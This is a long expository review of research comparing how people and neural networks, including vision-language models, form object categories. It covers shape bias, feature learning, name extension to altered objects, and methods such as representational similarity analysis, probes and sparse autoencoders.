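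Linda Smith's laboratory supplied photographs of ten sets of objects, each against five backgrounds. Inception chose the shape match in 68% of these 50 tests. It did so in 97% of another 30 tests, which were made from web photographs with white backgrounds.

The higher figure may reflect more than shape. In one of the web tests, the new object was a silver tuning fork, the colour match was a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings) and the shape match was a black tuning fork. The two tuning forks are the same kind of object and probably share many details besides their outline. Both collections compared shape with colour, not texture, so the results don't contradict the cue-conflict tests, in which networks of that period preferred texture.

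Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. All of them classified ImageNet about equally well. Their shape bias on the laboratory photographs averaged 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The researchers call this variation large, although it amounts to only two or three tests out of 50. Bias had no clear relation to accuracy across the copies, and the bias of a single network went up and down during training while its accuracy improved.

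They also tested a network designed to learn from single examples, which took Inception's embeddings as input. Its shape bias was 70% on the laboratory photographs and 100% on the web photographs, close to Inception's own. A bias in one component can therefore carry over to a system built on it.

Inception had trained on more than a million photographs, but a shape bias can arise from far less data. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) used abstract patterns and computer-made objects to control how much and what kind of data a network saw. Simple networks developed a shape bias after seeing 12 examples, three from each of four categories. They also describe an earlier network that acquired a shape bias for solid objects and a material bias for non-solid ones. The material bias suits words such as "sand".

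If so little training can produce a shape bias, different training might remove it just as easily. Comparing people and networks on tasks where another cue is more useful than shape can therefore show whether their biases have the same source.

### When shape is not the best cue

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, made such a comparison with adults and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They built figures from coloured patches, grouped the patches into segments, and assigned each figure to one of five categories. The overall arrangement of the segments, which gave the figure its shape, indicated the category. So did one other feature, which depended on the experiment:

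- a patch of a certain colour at a certain place
- the colour of one segment
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

After training, the researchers tested each learner on new figures. Some figures combined the shape of one category with the other feature of a different category. Some had only a useful shape, and others had the other feature on randomly scattered segments. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

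In the first version of each experiment, shape and one other feature both always indicated the right category. In three of the four experiments, the 25 people in each group mostly learned the shape. When they had to use only the other feature (the patch, the segment's colour or the patch size), they scored between 20% and 24%, so they had apparently learned nothing from it, although it was visible in every training figure. In the remaining experiment, the other feature was the colour of the whole figure, and 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. The network relied more on the other feature than on shape in all four experiments.

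In the second version, a fifth of the training figures had no coherent shape, while the other feature still always predicted the category. Someone who used shape and guessed for the remaining figures would get 80% + 20% × 20%, or 84%, right, compared with 100% using the other feature. People still relied on shape and ignored the other feature when it was the patch, the segment's colour or the patch size. When it was the colour of the whole figure, only 7 of 25 people relied on shape. The network now used the more predictive feature almost exclusively.

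These people relied on the less accurate cue, like the network in the second cow example. Shape was a shortcut for them as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues define the term, because it was more available but less predictive than the other feature. Their preference for shape doesn't show that they were better at finding what defined the categories.

Pretraining on repainted photographs made the ResNet-50 use shape more in the new task. But the network still switched to the other feature when that feature was more predictive, even when the researchers trained only the last of its 50 layers. This fits the results on Waterbirds, where the choice between cues also depended largely on the last layer.

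Malhotra and colleagues also tested whether people ignored the other features only because shape was easier. They scattered the segments in every figure so that only one feature was useful. People scored 98.7% when that feature was the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% when it was patch size. They stayed at chance when it was the segment's colour (21.5%) or the single patch (17.5%), although the network learned all four features.

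In a final experiment, the researchers told people which feature to use, showed them two examples, lengthened each display from one second to three and offered a larger bonus. The groups of ten people still scored at chance when the feature was the segment's colour or the single patch. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task exceeded the limits of working memory, which don't apply to a network, because a person has to find the relevant colour among several and remember which category goes with it.

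People had a lifetime of experience with objects before the experiment, and the network could go through its training images many times. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for every difference between people and the network. Still, the results suggest that people's shape bias depends partly on limits that networks don't share, so training a network to prefer shape may not make it learn new categories the way people do.

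### Children and a network with few labels

Adults have named objects for decades, so children may show more clearly how people learn from a few examples. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a ResNet-18. Each new category, such as "modi", depended on an object's shape, size or surface pattern.

The learner saw six pairs of objects. The experimenter named the modis in one, three or all six of the pairs, for example by saying that both objects were modis or that only one was. The learner then had to find the modis among 12 new objects, six of which belonged to the category.

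Qiu and Leong also varied alignment, which is how easily a learner can match the features of one object to those of another. In high-alignment pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the defining feature, while two modis had different colours, which helped to rule out colour. In low-alignment pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed in other ways too, and two modis had the same colour, so a learner could mistake colour for the defining feature. The table shows the percentage correct with one, three and six named pairs.

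| Defining feature | Alignment | Children (1 / 3 / 6) | Network (1 / 3 / 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | 100 / 96 / 96 | 53 / 69 / 80 |
| Shape | Low | 79 / 94 / 90 | 60 / 53 / 60 |
| Size | High | 69 / 88 / 100 | 91 / 90 / 90 |
| Size | Low | 56 / 62 / 48 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Pattern | High | 100 / 94 / 100 | 68 / 87 / 90 |
| Pattern | Low | 81 / 73 / 82 | 72 / 98 / 93 |

Low alignment reduced the children's scores by about 20 points on average, but the drop for shape was smaller and not statistically reliable. Naming more pairs made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for feature and alignment. The children therefore learned shape categories well from a single named pair, but had trouble with size when other features varied.

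Size was the easiest for the network to learn, and shape was the hardest. Naming more pairs helped it learn shape only when alignment was high. Size may have been easy because a large object covers more pixels, much as a network could tell stars from moons by counting white pixels.

The children and the network learned under different conditions. When the experimenter didn't name a pair, the children heard only "Look at these!", but the network still received a signal for whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The network also went through its training data 200 times, while the children saw each pair for six seconds. Their scores were calculated differently too. The children's score was the share of the six true members they found, so a child who picked all 12 objects would have scored 100%, while the network's score covered every image.

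Each figure for the children comes from only about eight children, so the differences between features within each group of learners are better evidence than the differences between children and networks. Qiu and Leong also leave the effects of pretraining and other architectures to later work, so the result for this ResNet-18 may not apply to a model already trained on many objects.

### A new name for an altered object

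Vision-language models already know many objects, and a researcher can give them a new name in a prompt without any further training. Tür and colleagues used this to test how far models and people extend a new name as the object changes. Their Novel Visual References Dataset has 90 visual concepts in three groups:

- 30 known things with made-up names, such as a chair called a "blomwich"
- 30 composed things, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster or a lion covered in feathers
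- 30 fully novel objects, which an image generator made from written descriptions of their outline, material, structure and colours

The researchers applied 11 kinds of edit to each object. Five were simple image operations: noise, rescaling, pixelation, JPEG compression and colour shifts. For the other six, they used an image generator to change the texture, background or artistic style, deform the shape, add parts or remove parts. Each edit had up to 20 steps of increasing strength. In a sequence that removed parts, for example, an animal lost one part after another until little of it remained. The dataset contains 19,176 images.

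The study tested five VLMs from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2-VL, Idefics3, Molmo 2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, a model saw the original object with its new name and four similar pictures with other captions. It then had to complete a caption for the edited object. Models used the new name most for novel objects and least for known ones, where GPT-4o mini in particular preferred the familiar word. Children are similarly reluctant to accept a second name for something that already has one.

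To compare models with people, the researchers showed participants only the original and the edited object and asked how strongly they agreed that both could have the new name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty adults gave 2,400 ratings, three for each of 800 image pairs.

Models and people ranked the edits in much the same order. Adding or removing parts lowered ratings most, followed by deforming the shape and then by degrading the artistic style. Changing the colour or background had little effect on most models. Across the seven kinds of edit that people rated, the rank correlation between models and people ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would mean an identical order.

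Some of this agreement comes from the large differences between kinds of edit. Among background edits alone, the correlation was 0.25 for GPT-4o mini and −0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though each correlation is based on only eight edit strengths.

Models also kept the new name for objects that people rejected. By the tenth step of shape deformation or part removal, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models still gave ratings between 4 (neutral) and 6 (agree). A high rank correlation can miss this difference because it compares only the order of the ratings, not their level.

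### Is the difference evidence of essentialism?

Familiarity also affected people's ratings, which by the last step were about two points lower on average for novel objects than for known ones. The models' ratings hardly differed between the two groups. Tür and colleagues consider this consistent with essentialism. On this reading, people think an object stays in an established category despite surface changes, while models rely mostly on visual similarity.

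But people may know more about how familiar things vary. They have seen dogs with three legs and chairs with and without arms, but only one picture of the novel object, so they can't tell whether a missing prong is minor damage or the loss of its defining feature. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people many varied examples of a novel object before the test. If the two-point gap then disappeared, knowledge of variation would be the better explanation.

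The familiar name could also help, because someone who recognises a rabbit in both pictures can conclude that the new word applies to both, whatever it means. With a novel object, there is no familiar name to link the two pictures.

The edits may also have differed in strength. Tür and colleagues found that image generators altered novel objects easily but had more trouble with known ones, and they suspect that the generators tended to preserve known objects. If the edited rabbit at step 20 looked more like its original than the edited novel object did to its own, people judging only by appearance would still have had reason to rate the rabbit higher.

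Keil's stories about altered animals and artefacts suggest a further prediction of essentialism, that people should be more likely to keep the original name for an altered animal than for an altered artefact. About two thirds of the known things in the dataset are animals, such as rabbits and moose, and the rest are artefacts, such as clocks and ladles. Tür and colleagues compare known, composed and novel things but do not compare animals with artefacts, so their results do not test this prediction.

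The models' ratings may also have been nearly equal because a model tends to agree with whatever it is asked. To check this, Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects. Its most common answer was 3, but it answered 6 ("agree") in 30% of cases. The people in the study had also seen a few unrelated pairs, as an attention check, and all of them disagreed every time.

Most of Qwen2-VL's mistaken 6s occurred when the second picture showed a novel object. A tendency to agree more readily about novel objects could hide a gap like the one in people. The researchers ran this check on only one of the five models, so the result can't explain the other four models' ratings.

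The form of the question also matters. The correlation between how often a model used the new name and how highly it rated the pairs was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.29 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's ratings agreed best with people's, but it was the least consistent between naming and rating, so its ratings alone are weak evidence about which category it would assign.

Some edits were also faulty. The researchers checked 100 pairs of successive steps by hand and found 18 unsuitable, because the intended change was missing or something else had changed too. In one type of error, the generator removed one part and added another elsewhere. People and models saw the same images, so these faults don't by themselves explain why the models agreed more. But they make it harder to attribute a rating to one kind of change, and errors can build up when each edit starts from the previous result.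 If 18% of steps were faulty, independently of one another, only about 14% of ten-step sequences would have no faults.

The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make some of the edits and to reject those in which it detected no clear change, so the remaining images may suit it better than they suit the other models.

### What a Keil-type test would need

Even perfect edits wouldn't repeat Keil's experiment, because a photograph of the altered raccoon doesn't show the animal's history. "Skunk" is a reasonable label for a model to assign from the photograph alone.

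A test for models would have to supply the history in words, in a series of pictures or in a video, and vary it separately from the final appearance. Suppose the animal starts life as a raccoon (R) or a skunk (S) and the last picture looks like one or the other. Let r(h, a) be the share of "raccoon" answers for history h and appearance a. The two effects are then

history effect = ½ [r(R, R) − r(S, R) + r(R, S) − r(S, S)]

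appearance effect = ½ [r(R, R) − r(R, S) + r(S, R) − r(S, S)].

A model that uses only the last picture has an appearance effect of 1 and a history effect of 0. For a model that uses only the animal's origin, these values are reversed. If a model always answers "raccoon", both effects are 0.

A large history effect would still not be enough, because a model could repeat the word "raccoon" from the story without considering what makes an animal a raccoon. The story should therefore identify the animal indirectly, for example by showing its parents without naming them. It should also use new animals and new operations, since a model may have read about Keil's raccoon in its training data.

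Altered artefacts would be another check, because a model that always kept the original name would differ from Keil's participants on these items. Researchers should also ask what young the altered animal would have, as Asplin did, because that answer can differ from the answer about its name.

None of the studies discussed so far involved giving a VLM such a history and asking what the altered thing is. The closest is *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests quantity instead of kind. The researchers filmed changes such as pouring liquid into a differently shaped glass or spreading out a row of coins. The quantity stayed the same in 192 videos and changed in 192 matched ones. They showed 112 VLMs 3 to 16 frames from each video and asked a question about the quantity, with three possible answers.

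The models' average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, where guessing would give 33%. Six people scored 98% on a smaller set of the questions. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, which suggests that many of them favoured one answer. Eighty-two of the models got both answers in a matched pair right less than 10% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

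The researchers replaced the video frames with blank images to see how much the models depended on the question alone. On questions where the quantity had stayed the same, the models answered "the same" 85.7% of the time with blank images and about 60% of the time with the real frames. The wording therefore encouraged the right answer on these questions, and the video made it less likely.

In a further test with 12 models, Luo and colleagues added written descriptions of what happened in the videos. The answers were still unbalanced. Models tended to answer "the same" about number and length, as before, but now tended to say that volume and size had changed.

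These results concern models available by early 2026, and newer models may follow videos better. The results still show how a Keil-type test could mislead. A model might answer that the altered animal is still a raccoon only because it is biased towards answering "no change", so the test needs matched videos in which another animal replaces the raccoon. A model that answers "skunk" might have relied on appearance or failed to follow the video. Asking it separately what happened to the animal would help distinguish these two explanations.

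## How categories are arranged inside the network

A model's answers can depend on how a question is worded, so researchers also study its embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes to represent images. These numbers serve as coordinates that give each image a position in a space. If a network groups images by kind, images of cows should lie close together, and closer to images of horses than to images of mugs. Such an arrangement may reflect only visual similarity, and it doesn't show that the network uses the grouping to assign labels.

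### Comparing distances

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, z₁ · z₂ / (|z₁| |z₂|), which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Hierarchical clustering turns a table of these distances into a tree by repeatedly joining the two closest images or groups. The distances count every dimension equally, but the last layer gives some dimensions much more weight than others, so two images can be far apart because of a difference that never affects a label.

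Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two sets of distances, such as a network's and those implied by people's ratings. Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how different three photographs are from each other: a cow on grass, a horse on grass and a mug on a table. Network A responds mostly to the objects, and network B only to the backgrounds.

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
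|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and horse | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cow and mug | 9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Horse and mug | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The RSA score is the correlation between people's ratings and a network's distances. The ratings differ from their average of 7 by −5, 2 and 3, and network A's distances differ from their average by −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Multiplying these differences in pairs and adding the products gives 2.4. Dividing by √(38 × 0.18), the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, gives a correlation of 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.99 for network B, even though it doesn't respond to the animals. More photographs would not prevent such a misleading score if the animals were always on grass and the mugs on tables.

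A high similarity score can also come from a small part of the embedding. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared many networks with brain scans. They kept fewer than ten dimensions of each network, chosen because other networks shared them, and the network's similarity to the brain changed little.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's embeddings while leaving the network unchanged, like the new last layer in the Waterbirds experiments. If a probe can separate animals from artefacts in new photographs, then a weighted sum of the embedding's values distinguishes the two. But a network can encode a feature and make little use of it, as the Waterbirds experiments showed.

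A probe trained on 100 photographs, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers, can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new photographs is informative. Even a probe for "animal" that does well on new photographs may have learned separate cues for dogs, cows and birds. Testing it on kinds of animals left out of its training would show whether different kinds share anything in the embedding.

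A probe can find only the categories that a researcher asks about. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without labels. It is a small network that turns an embedding z into a longer list of features f, most of them zero for any one image, and then tries to rebuild z from them:

f = ReLU(W₁z + b₁), ẑ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises |z − ẑ|² + λ Σ_k |f_k|. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then look at which images activate each feature, and might find that one responds to whales and another to woodwind instruments. But the penalty on active features can create or split patterns, and the original network never receives the list f. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers would have to change the feature's value, put the altered embedding back into the network and see whether the label changes.

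### Hierarchy in a network's mistakes

Researchers can infer category structure from a network's mistakes without analysing distances. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) counted how often ImageNet networks confused each pair of categories. In more than 98% of errors, the true and predicted categories were both natural objects, such as plants and animals, or both artefacts. If half the categories were natural, random errors would stay within one group only about half the time. Within both groups, most confusions fell within smaller clusters of related categories.

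The networks learned this hierarchy without being given it. AlexNet began to separate natural objects from artefacts after one pass through the training images, and smaller groups emerged during the second. Linear probes could separate the broad groups using early layers almost as well as using the output layer, but they needed later layers for finer distinctions.

These groups were often based on visible features such as shape, pose and background. Background helped identify fish, for example, and some units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals in similar poses. When the researchers removed colour from the test photographs, GoogLeNet's precision on fruit fell by 60%, compared with 3% for wheeled vehicles. It confused foods mainly with members of other groups, including tableware and cookware, which shows that it relied partly on colour to separate these foods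 from other groups.

Alsallakh and colleagues also added outputs to AlexNet's early layers and trained them to recognise broad groups of categories. The network's top five guesses then missed the right category for 13.0% of photographs, down from 19.6%. They attribute the whole improvement to the hierarchy, but the extra outputs also gave the early layers a more direct training signal. Outputs trained on random groups would provide that signal without the hierarchy, so comparing the two would separate these explanations.

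### Similarity ratings and lost divisions

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, compared networks with people's judgments of 120 animal photographs. Online workers gave each of the 7,140 possible pairs ten similarity ratings. The best network, a version of VGG, explained 43% of the variation in the average ratings. Older, hand-designed descriptions of edges and local detail explained less than 1%.

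The network's distances still lacked much of the structure in the ratings. Zebras were next to other zebras, but a tree built from the distances lost most of the major divisions between animals that appeared in a tree built from people's ratings. The researchers recovered these divisions by giving each feature k its own weight:

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

Here s_ij is the predicted similarity of images i and j, and f_ik is the value of feature k for image i. They fitted the weights to some of the ratings and tested them on others. The share of variation explained rose to 84%, while fits to shuffled features explained almost none.

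Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) covered six sets of photographs in a larger study, *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. The table shows the share of variation explained by VGG. In the ordinary test, the same photograph could appear in both training and test pairs, which the stricter test prevented.

| Photographs | Original features | Reweighted, ordinary test | Reweighted, stricter test |
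|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% |
| Cars | 51% | 79% | 58% |
| Fruit | 27% | 53% | 36% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% |
| Mixed | 37% | 72% | 54% |

Reweighting helped in every set, but much less in the stricter test. Weights fitted to fruit explained only 14% of the variation for animals, compared with 58% for the original features, so the method had not found weights that suited every domain.

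The reweighted features were useful for more than predicting the ratings. The researchers sorted new photographs into groups, using either the reweighted features or the original ones, and different participants, 720 for each version, then had to learn the groups. People learned the groups based on the reweighted features more easily. In the 2016 study, however, reweighting made the features slightly worse for sorting photographs into 19 types of animal, so the features that matter most to people's sense of similarity are not necessarily the most useful for assigning labels.

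Similarity ratings are also different from category choices. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (*Capturing human categorization of natural images*, 2020) collected more than 500,000 category judgments of 10,000 photographs from ten categories. They predicted the judgments best by combining network features with flexible cognitive models, which describe how people turn similarity into a choice. The features therefore contain information relevant to people's choices, but the network's own last layer may not choose in the same way, since the researchers fitted the cognitive models to human data.

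### Adjusting networks to human judgments

More recent work has tested broad and fine distinctions separately. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues asked people which of three images was the odd one out. For a network, the odd one out is the image left out of the most similar pair.

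Some sets contained three things from broadly different categories, some contained three from the same category, and others tested the boundary between categories. The researchers measured how often each network's choice matched the majority choice of the participants. With three things in each set, guessing would match a third of the time. The table shows the range of match rates across networks before and after an adjustment, and the agreement between people.

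| Type of comparison | Before | After | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before the adjustment, the networks did well at category boundaries, but one transformer did hardly better than chance across broad categories. Its embeddings of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better unadjusted networks.

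To adjust the networks, the researchers first made a "teacher" by transforming a large model's embeddings to predict people's odd-one-out choices. They clustered the teacher's embeddings of ImageNet photographs and used the clusters to select sets of three images. For each set, they used the distances between the embeddings to calculate the probability that each image was the odd one out. They then trained the other networks to match these probabilities, so that a small amount of human data could guide training on many more images.

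After this training, the networks' representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. The networks also matched the majority human choice across broad categories more often than people agreed with one another. This is possible because a majority choice averages out individual differences. If everyone gives the majority answer 75% of the time and each of the two other answers 12.5% of the time, two people agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the time.

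The adjustment also improved accuracy on all four BREEDS tasks, which test new subclasses, and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are better evidence that the arrangement matters than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the embeddings and then measured performance. However, BREEDS and the adjustment both use ImageNet photographs, so the networks may have learned to place papillons near other dogs before the test treated papillons as new. To attribute the gains to human judgments, researchers would also need to compare these results with those from the same training using a teacher not fitted to human judgments.

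### Matching objects without their names

RSA can miss fine differences because it treats a person's "dog" and the network's "dog" as the same category and measures only how well the distances between categories agree overall. Large distances between animals and vehicles can produce a high correlation even if the network's distances among animals don't match the person's.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a stricter test. They tried to match objects using only the distances between them, much as someone might line up two maps after removing the towns' names. The method chooses matches Γ to minimise

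Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where D_ij is the distance between objects i and j for people, D′_kl is the distance between k and l for the network, and Γ_ik is the weight of the match between i and k. A match counts as correct if it pairs an object with itself.

The researchers compared 27 models with human judgments of 1,854 objects. On RSA, most models trained with labels scored about 0.4, as did models trained without labels to recognise altered copies of the same image. CLIP models scored about 0.5. The matching test separated the models more clearly. The best CLIP models matched about 20% of objects correctly and some label-trained models matched about 10%, while models trained on images alone performed at chance, about 0.05%.

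Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language is important for fine distinctions. But many of the other models trained with labels or captions were also near chance when the researchers chose the solution with the best-fitting distances. These models reached about 10% only when the researchers chose the solution with the most correct matches, which requires knowing the answers. The models also differed in training data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

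The models trained by recognising altered copies formed clusters that resembled 20 broad human categories about as closely as those of label-trained models. They could do this and still perform poorly across broad categories in the odd-one-out test because clustering mainly tests whether each group holds together, while the odd-one-out test also depends on how the groups relate to one another. For example, a network can keep animals together and tools together but place the animals too close to the plants.

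### WordNet groups in DINOv2

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for broad categories inside DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on each of the model's 40 layers. They used the model's class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from the image patches as it passes through the layers.

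For each feature, they listed the ImageNet categories that activated it and found the smallest WordNet group containing them all. Coverage is the fraction of the categories in that group that activate the feature. For example, one feature in layer 24 responded to seven of the about 59 types of bird in ImageNet, so its coverage was 0.119. A coverage of 1 means that the feature responds to every category in the group and to none outside it.

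Most active features in layer 24 responded to a single category or to many unrelated ones. In layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one category and had a coverage of 1. The groups they responded to included whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. These results show that later layers match the hierarchy better, although the paper claims the opposite in its discussion. Linear probes also detected almost no category information in the early class tokens. This is consistent with the finding that early layers of older CNNs separate broad groups, because a transformer's early layers may hold the information in the image patches instead.

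Ninety features are less than 1% of that layer's features, and the groups named in the paper also have distinctive appearances. Whales are large, smooth animals photographed in or near water, and warships are grey vessels. The study shows that some patterns in DINOv2 match WordNet groups exactly, but it does not show that the model uses these patterns or that they depend on anything beyond appearance. Olson and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

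### Taxonomic knowledge in language

A vision-language model (VLM) might learn from text that a dog is a mammal, regardless of what its image embeddings contain. Many VLMs are made by taking a trained language model and training it further on images and text together. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven VLMs with the language models they were built from.

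All the questions were text-only. A model might read a description of a dog on a surfboard and have to say whether the scene contained any mammals. It got credit only if it also answered correctly when each of four wrong categories replaced "mammals", so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. Six of the seven VLMs did better than their original language models.

The researchers then tested whether the knowledge itself had changed. When asked directly, for example, whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Similarities between category words were also nearly the same before and after visual training, with RSA scores of at least 0.95 for each pair. But in the one pair the researchers examined in detail, the VLM more clearly separated questions with correct categories from those with wrong ones than the other model did. They conclude that visual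 training mainly helps a model apply taxonomic knowledge it already has.

This VLM did better on categories whose members look alike, so resemblance may help even when a question contains no image. Qin and colleagues note that they have no causal evidence for such a link. Their study also concerns representations of words and questions, so a correct answer about mammals doesn't show that the model's image encoder places a photograph of a whale near one of a cow.

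### Whether a hierarchy is more than resemblance

A tree of categories can arise from appearance alone. Suppose we describe animals by whether they have visible fur, four legs, horns and fins. A beagle matches a poodle on all four features, differs from a horned cow on one, and differs from a dolphin on three. If we join the most similar animals first, we group the dogs and then add the cow, much as WordNet does, without using anatomy or descent. The same procedure also groups the dolphin with the shark, even though dolphins are mammals.

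WordNet is also a dictionary rather than a biological theory. The ImageNet categories drawn from it include near-duplicates, such as two entries for missiles. Alsallakh and colleagues found such problems in about 5% of the categories. An evolutionary tree would be a better standard for animals, though related species often look alike too.

Training on labels can also create clusters. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows mathematically that efficient learning expands the space near category boundaries and compresses it within categories. It illustrates this with simple artificial data and handwritten digits. If the labels put china cows and living cows in one category, training would tend to bring them closer together in that space.

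People also judge similarity partly by appearance, so their ratings aren't an independent measure of kind. To address this, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, compared networks with models based on people's descriptions of visual features and of categories. The networks' last layers predicted similarity judgments better than most of the visual-feature models, but not better than the category models. The judgments therefore seem to include category information that the networks didn't fully capture, although people's descriptions may also have left out visual features that are hard to describe.

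Other controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | What it tests | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Whether the structure requires training | Takahashi and colleagues |
| Shuffled features | Whether flexible weights would fit any data | Peterson and colleagues |
| Simple descriptions of edges and detail | Whether basic visual cues are enough | Peterson and colleagues |
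| Adjusted embeddings | Whether changing the structure affects performance | Muttenthaler and colleagues |

Olson and colleagues didn't try assigning categories to random places in the WordNet tree, a useful control that would show how many matches occur by chance. Finding more matches with the real tree than with a random one would still not rule out visual resemblance as the explanation, because a network that grouped animals by appearance would produce the same result. A tree built from appearance would be a harder comparison.

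With distances, researchers can ask how much the taxonomy adds once they account for appearance. Let N be the network's distances, K the distances in a tree of kinds and V the differences in appearance. The partial correlation is

r(N, K given V) = [r_NK − r_NV r_KV] / √[(1 − r_NV²)(1 − r_KV²)].

Suppose the network's distances correlate 0.5 with the tree and 0.7 with appearance, and the tree and appearance correlate 0.6 with each other. The partial correlation between the network's distances and the tree, controlling for appearance, is then (0.5 − 0.42)/√(0.51 × 0.64), or about 0.14. Most of the apparent agreement with the tree would be due to appearance.

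This calculation needs a good measure of appearance, because any visual similarity the measure misses will be mistaken for knowledge of kinds. It also needs enough cases where grouping by appearance and grouping by kind give different results. Whales and warships are poor tests, since both groups are easy to recognise by sight. A more informative test would be whether an embedding places dolphins closer to cows than to sharks when all three are photographed against similar backgrounds.

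## When appearance and kind come apart

A dolphin looks like a shark but is more closely related to a cow. Cases like this test most directly whether a classifier groups images by kind or by appearance, because the two groupings differ.

Two good sources of misleading cases are objects that people make to look like animals and species that have evolved to look like other species.

### A mug shaped like a cow

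*The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used brain scans to compare how people's visual cortex responded to animals, ordinary objects and lookalikes. The greyscale pictures came in nine sets of three, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The patterns of brain activity for lookalikes were close to those for real animals and separate from those for other objects. Two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, instead grouped the lookalikes with the objects.

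People's judgments matched the networks better than they matched the scans. When rating the pictures' similarity, people placed the lookalikes between the animals and the objects, slightly closer to the objects. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) showed the same pictures to 30 volunteers and asked whether each one depicted a living animal. The volunteers answered correctly for 93.4% of the lookalikes.

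Chen and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the volunteers' scalps and trained a simple classifier to tell the three types of picture apart from the recordings. About a tenth of a second after a picture appeared, the classifier could distinguish lookalikes from objects almost as well as it could distinguish animals from objects. For most of the period from 80 to 272 milliseconds, it had much more trouble distinguishing lookalikes from animals, even when the volunteers' task was to group the lookalikes with the objects. Later in the response, the lookalikes were about midway between the animals and the objects.

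The volunteers therefore knew that the mug was a mug while their visual cortex responded to it much as it responds to a cow. A cow-shaped mug is a mug, so on this test the networks' grouping matched kind better than visual cortex did. But the networks could have grouped it this way without using any of the properties that make an object a mug.

### Retraining a network on lookalikes

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, looked for training that would make a network group lookalikes with animals. Their 99 test images, 33 each of animals, ordinary objects and lookalikes, included the 27 pictures from the earlier study. They measured the distance between each pair of images as 1 minus the correlation between the network's output scores for the two images.

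They then compared these distances with two ideal patterns. In the "object" pattern, lookalikes are close to objects and far from animals, and in the "animal" pattern the reverse is true. The table shows how each network's distances correlate with each pattern. All the networks except CLIP are versions of AlexNet.

| Training | Object pattern | Animal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.60 | 0.07 |
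| Fine-tuned with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned with lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned on animals and objects, without lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Repainted ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Ecoset, whose categories reflect daily life better | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, with feedback connections added | 0.60 | 0.09 |
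| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 |

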